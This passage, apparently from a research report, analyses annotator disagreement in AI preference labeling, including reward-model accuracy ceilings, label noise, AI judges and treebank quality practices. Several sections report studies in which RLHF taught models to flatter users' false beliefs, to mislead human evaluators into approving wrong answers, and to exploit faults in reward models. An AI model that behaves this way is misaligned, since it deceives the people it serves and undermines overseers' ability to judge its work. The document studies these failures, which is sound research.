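| Situation | Two people conflict | One person conflicts with themselves | "No preference", if allowed |
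|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a favourite, but it changes at random from one occasion to the next | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always favour A and half always favour B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A dataset needs both repeated labels and a "no preference" option to tell the three situations apart. Repeated labels identify the one with two stable camps, and a "no preference" option separates the other two.

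Most cases are less extreme. If half the annotators choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, two randomly chosen annotators will disagree 50% of the time. Each annotator will contradict their own earlier answer 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these rates, here 32 percentage points, measures stable differences between people. It equals twice the variance of the annotators' probabilities of choosing A. If people contradict themselves as often as they contradict others, the gap is zero and there is no sign of stable differences.

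The proof assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on the first. Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes their preferences look more stable than they are. Waiting longer between the two answers reduces this problem but gives people more time to change their minds.

Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, propose a similar way to read the two rates. If annotators agree with themselves but not with each other, they probably have different perspectives. If they agree with neither themselves nor each other, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the work may be poor. Few researchers collect the data needed to tell these cases apart. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported self-agreement.

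The gap is also hard to calculate from existing preference data. For example, no two participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that PRISM has the same limitation, because each conversation has only one participant. Some evidence comes from a related task, judging how the meanings of two sentences are related. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed one such dataset and found that annotators' stable tendencies mattered more than the difficulty of the items.

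A stable difference between annotators can still come from an error. An annotator who always tags "worth" as an adjective is consistent but, under the SUSANNE scheme, always wrong. Repeated labels can show that a conflict will persist, but someone still has to decide whether the task allows both answers.

### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use self-disagreement to estimate how people would split if nobody had lapses or passing changes of mind. They call the label someone would choose most often, if they judged the same item many times without remembering their answers, that person's primary label. The method has four steps:

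1. Measure *r*, the rate at which annotators contradict themselves on similar items.
2. Calculate *f*, the chance that a single answer differs from the annotator's primary label. Two answers conflict when exactly one of them differs, so *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*))/2.
3. Correct each label's share. With two labels, the corrected share is (observed share − *f*)/(1 − 2*f*), with any negative result set to zero.
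4. Score a system against the corrected shares.

For example, if we ignore the tie option in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, its 68% self-agreement gives an *r* of 0.32 and an *f* of (1 − √0.36)/2, or 0.2. If six of ten annotators prefer response A, the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or 67%.

| Observed split | Estimated split of primary labels |
|---|---|
| 60–40 | 67–33 |
| 70–30 | 83–17 |
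| 80–20 | 100–0 |

An 80–20 split can therefore occur even if everyone's primary label is A, as long as each person gives the other answer 20% of the time. With a 60–40 split, correcting for the same 20% rate would still leave about a third of people preferring B, and a system that always chose A would disappoint them.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to tasks other than comparing AI responses. The next table shows the best accuracy a system could reach by always giving the most common label, measured first against everyone's original labels and then against the estimated primary labels.

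| Task | Original labels | Primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| How credible is this article? | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| How adult is this web page? | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| What object is in this picture? | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Which meaning does this word have here? | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Correcting for self-disagreement removed about a quarter of the mismatches on credibility and almost none on adult content, where people apparently applied different standards. Hardly any conflict remained in the word-meaning task, which is the closest to treebank annotation.

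Only the adult-content row uses real repeated labels. The other datasets had none, so Gordon and colleagues estimated *f* from how well a statistical model could predict each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators. On adult content, this method gave 83.5% instead of 79.5%, so it may also overstate how much of the conflict is unstable in the other tasks.

They also tested the method on online comments that some people had each labelled at least three times as toxic or not toxic. They treated each person's most frequent answer for a comment as that person's primary label. The correction closed 27% of the gap between accuracy calculated from single labels and accuracy calculated from primary labels.

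The method also depends on people having a primary label. If they were guessing, they would disagree with themselves 50% of the time, so *f* would be 0.5 and the formula would divide by zero. The method therefore cannot recover preferences from the non-attitudes that concern Ghafouri and colleagues.

### Which questions have a right answer?

Treebank teams could more easily decide who was wrong because they could make an analysis correct by convention, as SUSANNE's manual did for "worth".

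Some preference questions also have answers that can be checked. Annotators can check a claim against a source, and they can check whether a response followed the prompt by comparing the two, as with the five-day surfing trip. An annotator who gets either wrong has made a mistake.

Unclear prompts are more like the surname "Medau", because a missing fact would settle the disagreement. The person who typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" presumably knew which kind of answer they wanted, but the annotators had to guess and could reasonably guess differently.

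The right length, tone and technical level depend more on what the user wants than on any general rule. The same explanation of Schrödinger's cat can be too simple for a physics student and too difficult for a child. On contested values, even a complete description of the user would not determine what the response should be. Settling disagreements by convention therefore does more harm in preference labeling than in choosing a tag for "his" in "his car". A rule that longer answers are better would help annotators agree, but many users would still want short ones.

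A single preference label often combines several of these questions, and annotators who agree on each one may still weigh them differently.

### Can a developer's guidelines define a right answer?

Developers can reply that they are building a product, not surveying opinion, and may decide that it should answer briefly or stay neutral on politics. If the guidelines call for brief answers, an annotator who rewards a long one is wrong under them, even if they prefer it.

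Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that annotation can legitimately have either of two aims. Descriptive annotation collects people's own opinions, while prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one view set out in the guidelines. To compare the two, the researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful.

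| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement on a contested subject, while a short definition made no real difference. This is strong evidence for the developers' reply, and it suggests that giving annotators only a sentence about what "helpful" means may not be enough. As with SUSANNE, the high agreement shows only that people could apply the rules.

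Detailed definitions burden annotators, who must remember them. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave people very detailed definitions of harmful content, one of which ran to more than 300 lines. Three annotators disagreed on 30% of conversations when judging whether someone was seeking help with non-violent crime. Three AI models given the same document disagreed on 8%. The annotators commonly erred by assigning a conversation to a neighbouring category without checking whether the definition in front of them also applied. For harassment and hate speech, people were unanimous at least 95% of the time.

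General rules for how an AI system should behave are harder to apply. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior." According to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*, OpenAI intended the document partly as guidance for the people who label its training data.

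Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, asked three AI models to judge whether responses complied with the full model spec. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time, and kappa for all three was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the rules. Agreement would probably be higher on everyday requests, because the researchers designed the prompts to bring two values into conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. There is a right response for accuracy and a different one for following instructions, so annotators need a further rule about which comes first.

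Guidelines can also deliberately leave a choice to the user. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), personalisation in ChatGPT may not override any principle above the "guideline" level, so it can still adapt principles at that level. If a user's wishes decide how long an answer should be, two annotators who have never met that user can choose different lengths without either breaking a rule.

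## How far does disagreement limit reward models and AI judges?

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot match both an annotator who likes short answers and one who likes long ones. How often it must disagree with annotators depends on how their choices split on each pair of responses. Most developers describe that split with the Bradley-Terry model.

### The Bradley-Terry model

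Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. In the version used for AI responses, each response has a fixed score. When someone compares two responses, random noise shifts both scores a little, and the person picks the response with the higher result. For a particular kind of noise, the probability of picking the first response is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the first response's score minus the second's. This is the formula used in training reward models. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

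| Score difference | Share who prefer the higher-scoring response | Chance that two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

The model therefore implies that people will disagree about close pairs. A reward model that had learned exactly the right scores would still mispredict 27% of individual labels on pairs whose scores differ by one point. More training on the same kind of labels would not help, because the training loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of people who chose each response.

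The formula also gives a 73–27 split the same one-point difference whether the minority firmly prefers the other response or everyone wavers.

### The ceiling at 72.6% agreement

OpenAI's training labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. The earlier formula for two labels then puts the best possible accuracy against one labeller's choices between 72.6% and (1 + √0.452)/2, or 83.6%. Given OpenAI's margin of error of 1.5 points, the upper figure could be anywhere from 82.5% to 84.7%.

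The ceiling is 72.6% if labellers are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. It is 83.6% if every pair splits about 84–16, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.6 in the Bradley-Terry model. Real score differences surely vary from pair to pair, and if they followed a bell curve centred on zero, the ceiling would be about 80%.

Two labels per pair cannot show which of these is closest to the truth, and three are no better. If a share *p* of people prefer the first response, two of them agree with probability 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*), and three are unanimous with probability 1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*). The first figure determines the second, so at 72.6% agreement about 59% of pairs will get three matching labels whatever the mix. Four labels do separate the two extremes:

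| Four annotators' votes | 45% of pairs unanimous, the rest even | Every pair split 84–16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 52% | 49% |
| 3–1 | 27% | 40% |
| 2–2 | 21% | 11% |

A team that collected four independent labels on a few hundred pairs could therefore narrow the range by counting the even splits.

The formula assumes that both labels come from the same group of people, so it does not fit Anthropic's 63%, which compares researchers with crowd workers. If the members of each group always agreed with one another but the two groups differed on 37% of pairs, the formula would put the ceiling at no more than 75.5%, even though a reward model could match the workers every time. The 63% is still a lower limit on the ceiling, because the best possible system would match the workers at least as often as the researchers do on the same pairs.

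### How accurate are reward models on human choices?

Recent accuracies mostly fall within or below this range. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on 891 pairs for which a user had picked a winner.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| General | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Other | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

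Over all the pairs, the proprietary model was right about 75% of the time and the public model 62%. Disagreement between people cannot explain the difference, because both models were scored against the same labels. Since one model reached 75%, the ceiling for these pairs is probably at least about that high, and the public model was well short of it. Nobody measured agreement on these pairs, so we don't know whether the proprietary model was close to the ceiling.

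The 87.5% for mathematics is higher than OpenAI's agreement figure of 83.6%, but it does not exceed any limit. OpenAI measured agreement on different pairs, and people probably agree more often when an answer can be checked. Leaving out ties also raises the limit, because it removes many close pairs. The 87.5% comes from only 120 pairs, so it is uncertain by about six points either way.

A model's accuracy can exceed the raw agreement between annotators, but researchers still treat that agreement as the limit. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reports 65.68% accuracy for a trained model and calls the experts' 71.4% agreement "a practical upper bound". It concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. But 71.4% is the lowest the limit could be. It could be as high as 82.7% against one expert's labels, or 92%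 against the majority of three experts. The model may therefore have had between about 6 and 26 points left to gain.

A low score can also look like the effect of noisy labels when the model is simply missing something. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on Anthropic's preference data, and none reached 0.74 on a measure called ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then gave the models four extra facts about each response: its length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the prompt. The best model rose to 0.84 on the same kind of labels. (This measure is not the same as accuracy, so the resemblance to 83.6% is a coincidence.)

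### Tests with a known answer

Some tests of reward models do not depend on anyone's preference, because they pair a response known to be correct with wrong ones. In most of RewardBench 2, for example, a model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. If the response marked correct is right, a reward model can score 100% however much people would disagree about it.

*IsoVRBench* (2026) tests people and reward models on pairs of AI-generated videos. One video in each pair has been damaged in a known way or made with a weaker generator, so the other should be better. People chose the better video in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of change, and beat the best of nine reward models on every type. The gap was smallest for videos made with fewer generation steps, where people scored 84% and the best model 80.5%. With 45 pairs per type, that gap could be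 due to chance.

The paper calls the human scores a ceiling, but a model could score higher by noticing damage that people overlook. In the same paper, people compared videos from three similar generators, where there was no known answer. Raters agreed only 59.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.18. For a reward model scored against one of those raters, the ceiling would be between 59% and 72%.

The same accuracy therefore means different things on the two kinds of test. A reward model with 75% accuracy on a test with known answers is wrong a quarter of the time, but one that predicts human choices with 75% accuracy may be nearly as good as possible.

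### What random errors do to a reward model

Random disagreement matters less for training than for scoring. Suppose that 90% of people prefer response A, but 30% of all labels are accidentally reversed. A then wins 66% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and its lead in score shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.7. Random reversals leave the responses in the right order as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels, but a model needs more data to learn that order because the signal is weaker.

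In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with HelpSteer2 data. They replaced some of the labels with random choices from a seven-point scale, trained a reward model on the result, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels replaced at random | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

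Replacing a label at random is milder than reversing it, because a random label often favours the right response by chance. With 75% of the labels replaced, roughly 57% still favoured the same response as before, 32% favoured the other and the rest were ties. The reward model's accuracy fell by only 12 points. When Afsharrad and colleagues instead moved every label one step up or down the scale, accuracy did not fall (84.6%), because this rarely changes which response is preferred.

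In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained four reward models on each. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. The paper calls the datasets extremely "noise invariant", which is too generous at the lower end. A model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of it would be right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The models' predicted probabilities also moved towards 50%, which fits this calculation better than "noise invariant" does and means the models became less confident instead of confidently wrong.

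Real errors are spread less evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's data are noisy and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more of them. An average error rate below 50% therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn the right order for every type of prompt. If people choose the wrong response to one type 60% of the time, the model will learn the wrong order for that type, even if nearly all the other labels are right.

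When Wang and colleagues scored Anthropic's pairs with ten reward models, the average score favoured the rejected response in about a quarter of the pairs. A new reward model trained only on the fifth of pairs with the most suspicious labels did worse than guessing on a validation set, and reversing those labels made it much better. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of Anthropic's labels that differed from a model's, and an assistant trained on the altered labels improved more than one trained on the originals.

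These results show that many of the reversed labels conflicted with the rest of the data, but those labels may not have been mistakes, because a minority of annotators with consistent but unusual tastes would produce the same pattern. A reward model is also unlikely to flag an error that most annotators make, since it has learned the same error from their labels.

### What shared errors do

Adding raters has opposite effects on the two kinds of error. In both cases in the next table, one response is really better. In the first case, each rater independently has a 30% chance of choosing the worse response by mistake. In the second, a feature such as a confident tone leads 70% of people to choose the worse response.

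| Number of raters | Majority is right: random slips | Majority is right: shared liking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% |

Agreement between two raters is 58% in both cases, so measuring it would not reveal the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same point about conditions that affect a whole team. If all raters work under the same conditions, they may share any bias those conditions cause, and agreement checks will not remove it.

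The best-documented shared preference is for longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which an AI annotator that applied this preference matched 57.1% of human choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of responses, and 57.7% of those in PRISM. The preference is only slight, and longer answers are sometimes better, but training can greatly amplify a slight preference.

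In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β*r*), where *r* is its score and β is the strength of the training. If people choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 57% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices will score the longer one 0.28 points higher. With β at 10, an assistant that wrote the longer version 20% of the time before training will write it 81% of the time afterwards. Random errors do not build up like this, because they do not consistently favour any kind of response.

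Early experiments found such an effect. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) concluded that RLHF relied on making responses longer "to a surprising extent". According to *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), another 2023 study found that a reward based only on length could reproduce most of the gains from RLHF.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied a more harmful preference, the one for responses that agree with the user. A reward model can learn this preference only from pairs in which one response agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds over such pairs determines which kind of response the reward model scores higher on average. The kind that wins more comparisons can therefore still score lower. For example, if agreeing responses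 win nine comparisons by 55–45 and lose a tenth by 95–5, the reward model will on average favour correction.

They then tested public reward models on questions to which they had added a false belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. The researchers also had an assistant write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. The experiment shows how biased scores affect an assistant, but it does not prove that human raters caused the bias, because the researchers did not examine the labels used to train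 each reward model.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how RLHF affected human evaluators. The researchers, who knew the right answers, had people judge whether a model's answers from before and after RLHF were correct.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
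| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | |

The model's answers barely became more correct, but it became better at convincing people. With the task-specific reward, its evaluators were less accurate than chance. On the question task, they were also more often completely confident about wrong answers. A developer who used approval as the gold standard would have counted all three rows as progress.

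### Learning from split votes

A reward model can learn from the share of votes in each pair instead of a single majority label. The Bradley-Terry formula allows this, but it can represent a 60–40 split only as a small difference in score and cannot record that a response divides people.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each response an average score and a standard deviation that measures how much people's opinions of it vary. If one response's average score is one point higher and both responses have a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 76% of people will prefer the higher-scoring one. If both standard deviations are 3, it predicts 59%.

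Votes alone cannot determine the scores and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. A large lead with much disagreement therefore fits the votes as well as a small lead with little disagreement. To separate the two cases, Fang and colleagues add two "anchor" labels to each response, one for whether it passes a low quality threshold and one for whether it passes a high threshold. In their experiments, other AI models supplied these labels.

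The table compares four ways of training a small reward model on human votes from MultiPref and HelpSteer3. PPE-P is a test built from human preferences.

| Training method | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Vote shares, with variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
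| Vote shares, with variance and anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The method in the last row uses anchors from the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Compared with majority labels, it gained 4.5 and 6.1 points on RewardBench but only about one point on human preferences. Most of the RewardBench gain appeared when the anchors were added, and they bring in another AI model's judgments of quality. Learning from the split itself had a small and uneven benefit.

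Vote shares had a clearer effect on confidence. On PPE-P, the model trained on MultiPref's majority labels had a Brier score of 0.295. This score measures the error in predicted probabilities, and predicting 50% every time would have given a better one, 0.25. Training on vote shares lowered the score to 0.236.

This may matter when developers use the reward model to train an assistant. In that experiment, assistants trained with majority labels, or with variance but no anchors, soon got worse because they exploited faults in the reward model, while the anchored version stayed stable. Fang and colleagues also found that choosing responses by a score that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty gave better results than choosing by the average score. But another reward model judged these responses, so people might not have noticed the same improvement.

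### When an AI judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other

AI judges are language models that compare or rate responses in place of people, and researchers usually evaluate them by their agreement with human labels. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early and influential 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that strong judges matched people's preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons, while people agreed with each other on 81%.

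A judge that always makes the most common choice will match a random person more often than another random person does, for the same reason that a parser can. A higher agreement rate therefore does not mean that the judge understands people's preferences better than people do. Comparing the judge with a majority vote increases its apparent lead.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared the persuasiveness of two arguments agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. An AI judge agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time, but the average majority contained only 65.2% of the votes. If the judge was equally likely to agree with large and small majorities, it matched individual people about 57% of the time (0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348), hardly more than they matched each other. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because the judge tended to agree with people more often when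 their preferences were stronger.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with people on equal terms, using human ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (the short notes in which programmers describe a change). Researchers normally compare the judge with the median human rating but compare people with one another. The paper also compared each person with the median of the other raters.

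On messages whose explanations divided the raters, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median rating, while the raters had an alpha of 0.40 with each other. Comparing each rater with the median of the others raised the human alpha to 0.57, which was not statistically significantly different from GPT-4's. Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below people on every criterion, though the gaps for readability and for explaining a change were small or uncertain.

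Testing a judge only on items where people disagree creates a second illusion, that the judge outperforms people. People's agreement on those items is low by definition, but the judge's ratings played no part in the selection. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the median rating, while agreement among people was close to zero. He et al. then treated one human rater as the judge and used the other two to pick the disputed summaries. That rater appeared to beat the others by even more than GPT-4-turbo had.

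Newer models did not consistently do better in tests by He and colleagues. When rating how well commit messages explained a change, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had alphas of 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the older GPT-4 and 0.78 for people. The tests reused the original studies' prompts, which may have suited the older judges better. More capable models' disagreements with the raters may also be justified, but they still lower alpha.

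### Tests for replacing annotators

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a statistical test that compares an AI model with human annotators on equal terms. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person matches the remaining annotators more closely. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators, with an allowance for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets and found that models could replace people in some cases but not others.

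That test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which large preference projects rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human labels for each, then replaces one human label with the model's. The model passes if agreement in the mixed group is not meaningfully lower than in the all-human group. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in roughly half of the cases tested, and the result depended mainly on the task.

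Passing either test means that a model's judgments resemble the annotators', which could happen because it shares their preference for long or confident answers. Using several AI judges may not help much, because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. *JABER* (2026) warns that a group of judges may therefore provide much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

The pattern of a judge's disagreements matters as well as their number. In *DSArena* (2026), three current AI judges each matched human votes on 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons between AI systems that analyse data. Many measured rates of agreement between people are similar. But the judges' rankings of the systems matched the human ranking only loosely, whereas random disagreements would have left the order roughly the same, given enough comparisons. Chance could explain part of the difference, since 500 comparisons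 are few for ranking many systems. A difference in taste also contributed, as people chose the faster of two analyses 37.4% of the time and the judges 31.1%.

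## Which treebank practices would make preference labels more reliable?

Treebank teams used written guidelines, training, independent double annotation, and review or adjudication to keep their labels consistent. AI developers have borrowed parts of all four. These practices help most when annotators disagree because of a slip, a missing fact or a missing rule, but they can do harm when annotators disagree because they want different things from a response.

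### Guidelines that record decided cases

When a treebank team settles a hard case, it writes the decision down so that annotators treat similar cases the same way. SUSANNE's rule for "worth" is one example. Detailed rules can raise agreement greatly even on contested subjects, as they did in labeling hateful Twitter posts.

Preference projects have often settled hard cases less formally than treebank projects. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers answered labellers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic had a similar channel. A 2019 project gave its labellers about 100 example comparisons along with the instructions. An answer given in chat helps only the people who read it, unless someone copies it into the guidelines.

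Experts need time to write good guidelines, and a new rule may mean relabeling older items. Annotators also break clear rules. The Penn guidelines required an adjective tag for hyphenated modifiers before a noun. In *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation*, Dickinson and Meurers (2003) found 8,605 cases that followed the rule and 2,466 with a noun tag, most of which broke it. In "stock-index futures", annotators tagged "stock-index" as an adjective 41 times and as a noun 36 times. A program can search for violations of a rule like this, but a person usually has to check whether annotators followed a rule about tone or helpfulness.

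### Training and selection

Long training is hard to provide at the scale of preference data. Giving each of the 6,400 annotators behind HelpSteer3-Preference the same 21 hours of training as the Penn annotators would have taken about 134,000 hours, or 67 years of full-time work.

Developers more often screen labellers than train them for months. According to Coyne, OpenAI compared candidates' labels with those of its researchers and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. This screening did not obviously raise agreement among the labellers.

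Selecting annotators may help more when the existing labels are very poor. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker had online workers check labels for difficult texts and images in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* (2022). In a small pilot, workers with long experience and good records gave more reliable labels on all the datasets. But these workers were mostly checking what a picture showed or what a text expressed, and experience may help less when people are choosing the response they prefer.

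### Double annotation, review and adjudication

Independent double annotation exposes slips. If two annotators each choose the wrong response in 10% of pairs, and their slips are independent, they will disagree on 18% of pairs and share a wrong label on only 1%. Double annotation requires at least twice as many labels.

Preference projects often collect several labels per pair and usually combine them by voting or averaging. Asking a third person only when the first two disagree would produce the same final labels as a majority vote of three. At OpenAI's 72.6% agreement rate, this would take an average of 2.27 labels per pair instead of three.

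Adjudication differs from voting because an adjudicator can check facts, for example by opening a web link or seeing whether a surfing plan covers five days. But if the annotators disagree about how long an answer should be, the adjudicator can only add a third opinion, and the final label hides their disagreement.

A second label from someone who hasn't seen the first is better evidence about a preference than one person's review of the existing label. Review costs less than full double annotation, and Dickinson and Meurers cite a study in which one reviewer reduced the share of wrong tags in a German corpus from 3.3% to 1.2%. But a reviewer of preferences has less to check a label against and may simply accept it.

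### Finding errors by looking for variation

Treebank teams can also find mistakes without annotating anything twice, because large corpora repeat themselves. Dickinson and Meurers wrote a program that searches for identical strings of words with different tags. For example, this string appears more than once in the Wall Street Journal corpus:

> to ward **off** a hostile takeover attempt by two European shipping concerns

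The word "off" is tagged as a preposition in one place and as a particle (a small word that belongs to the verb) in another. The surrounding words are the same, so at least one tag is almost certainly wrong.

The program starts with single words that have more than one tag, then extends each into a longer string, one word at a time, as long as the string still occurs elsewhere with different tags. With strings of six words or more, it found 2,495 places where the tags varied. Dickinson and Meurers inspected them all and judged that 2,436 (98%) involved errors. Nearly all the exceptions were at the edge of a string, where the adjacent word could change the analysis. For instance, "joined" is a past tense on its own but a participle after "has".

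In 140 of the 2,436 cases, the tags should clearly have matched, but the guidelines did not settle which tag was right. For example, annotators tagged "Brothers" in "Salomon Brothers" as singular 42 times and plural 30 times. The method therefore finds gaps in the guidelines as well as annotators' mistakes. It cannot find an error in a string that occurs only once, or an error that annotators made every time.

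### Repeats, swaps and cycles

Preference datasets contain few natural repetitions, so a team has to create them. The closest equivalent to a natural repetition is showing an annotator the same pair again after a delay. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people shown a pair again this way made the same choice 68% of the time.

Some of the repeated pairs should appear in the opposite order, because an annotator who always picks the response on the left will look perfectly consistent if the order never changes. *EmoPrefer* (2025) measures this kind of consistency in AI judges as the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same item in both orders. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every AI comparison in both orders, and recording a tie or asking a person if the choice changes.

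Annotators are also inconsistent when the order stays the same, so a team needs to repeat some comparisons in the same order and others with the order swapped. If annotators change their choice in 30% of same-order repeats and 38% of swapped ones, position accounts for only the extra eight percentage points.

A third check is for cycles, in which an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An annotator choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, while one with a fixed ranking would produce none. The check requires annotators to compare all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt. It does not work if they rank all the responses at once, as OpenAI's did, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle even if the annotator is unsure.

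Cycles in majority labels are harder to interpret, because they can arise even when each annotator is consistent. If three people rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

All three checks give weaker evidence of error than inconsistent tagging does in a treebank. When someone reverses a preference, either choice may be the mistake, or the person may have no preference.

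### How much do more raters help?

A majority vote cancels random differences between raters, but how much it helps depends on how they split. The table shows the highest expected accuracy a system could reach against the majority label. The first two percentage columns are both consistent with OpenAI's 72.6% agreement.

| Raters per pair | Every pair splits 83.6–16.4 | 45% of pairs unanimous, the rest even | Every pair splits 60–40 |
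|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.6% | 72.6% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 72.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 96.6% | 72.6% | 68.3% |
| 7 | 98.3% | 72.6% | 71.0% |

With an 83.6–16.4 split, using three raters instead of one raises the ceiling by nine points, and adding two more raises it by about four. Extra raters don't help on evenly split pairs, because the majority is random however many people vote.

Wong and colleagues repeated an earlier project in which five workers had voted on whether existing labels were correct, and compared the new majority votes with the old ones. In three of the nine datasets, the two votes matched no more often than expected by chance. The items were unusually hard, since an algorithm had picked them as likely errors, but the result shows that five votes do not guarantee a reproducible label.

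The table also assumes that raters vote independently. Shared working conditions can make their errors correlated, which reduces the effective sample size, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes. If the correlation between raters' errors is 0.2, the average of five raters' judgments is only as precise as the average of about 2.8 independent ones.

### More raters or more pairs?

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between labelling more items and collecting more labels for each. To study this choice, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings that resembled real data on toxic and offensive posts. They then tested how reliably different designs distinguished an ideal model from a slightly distorted one.

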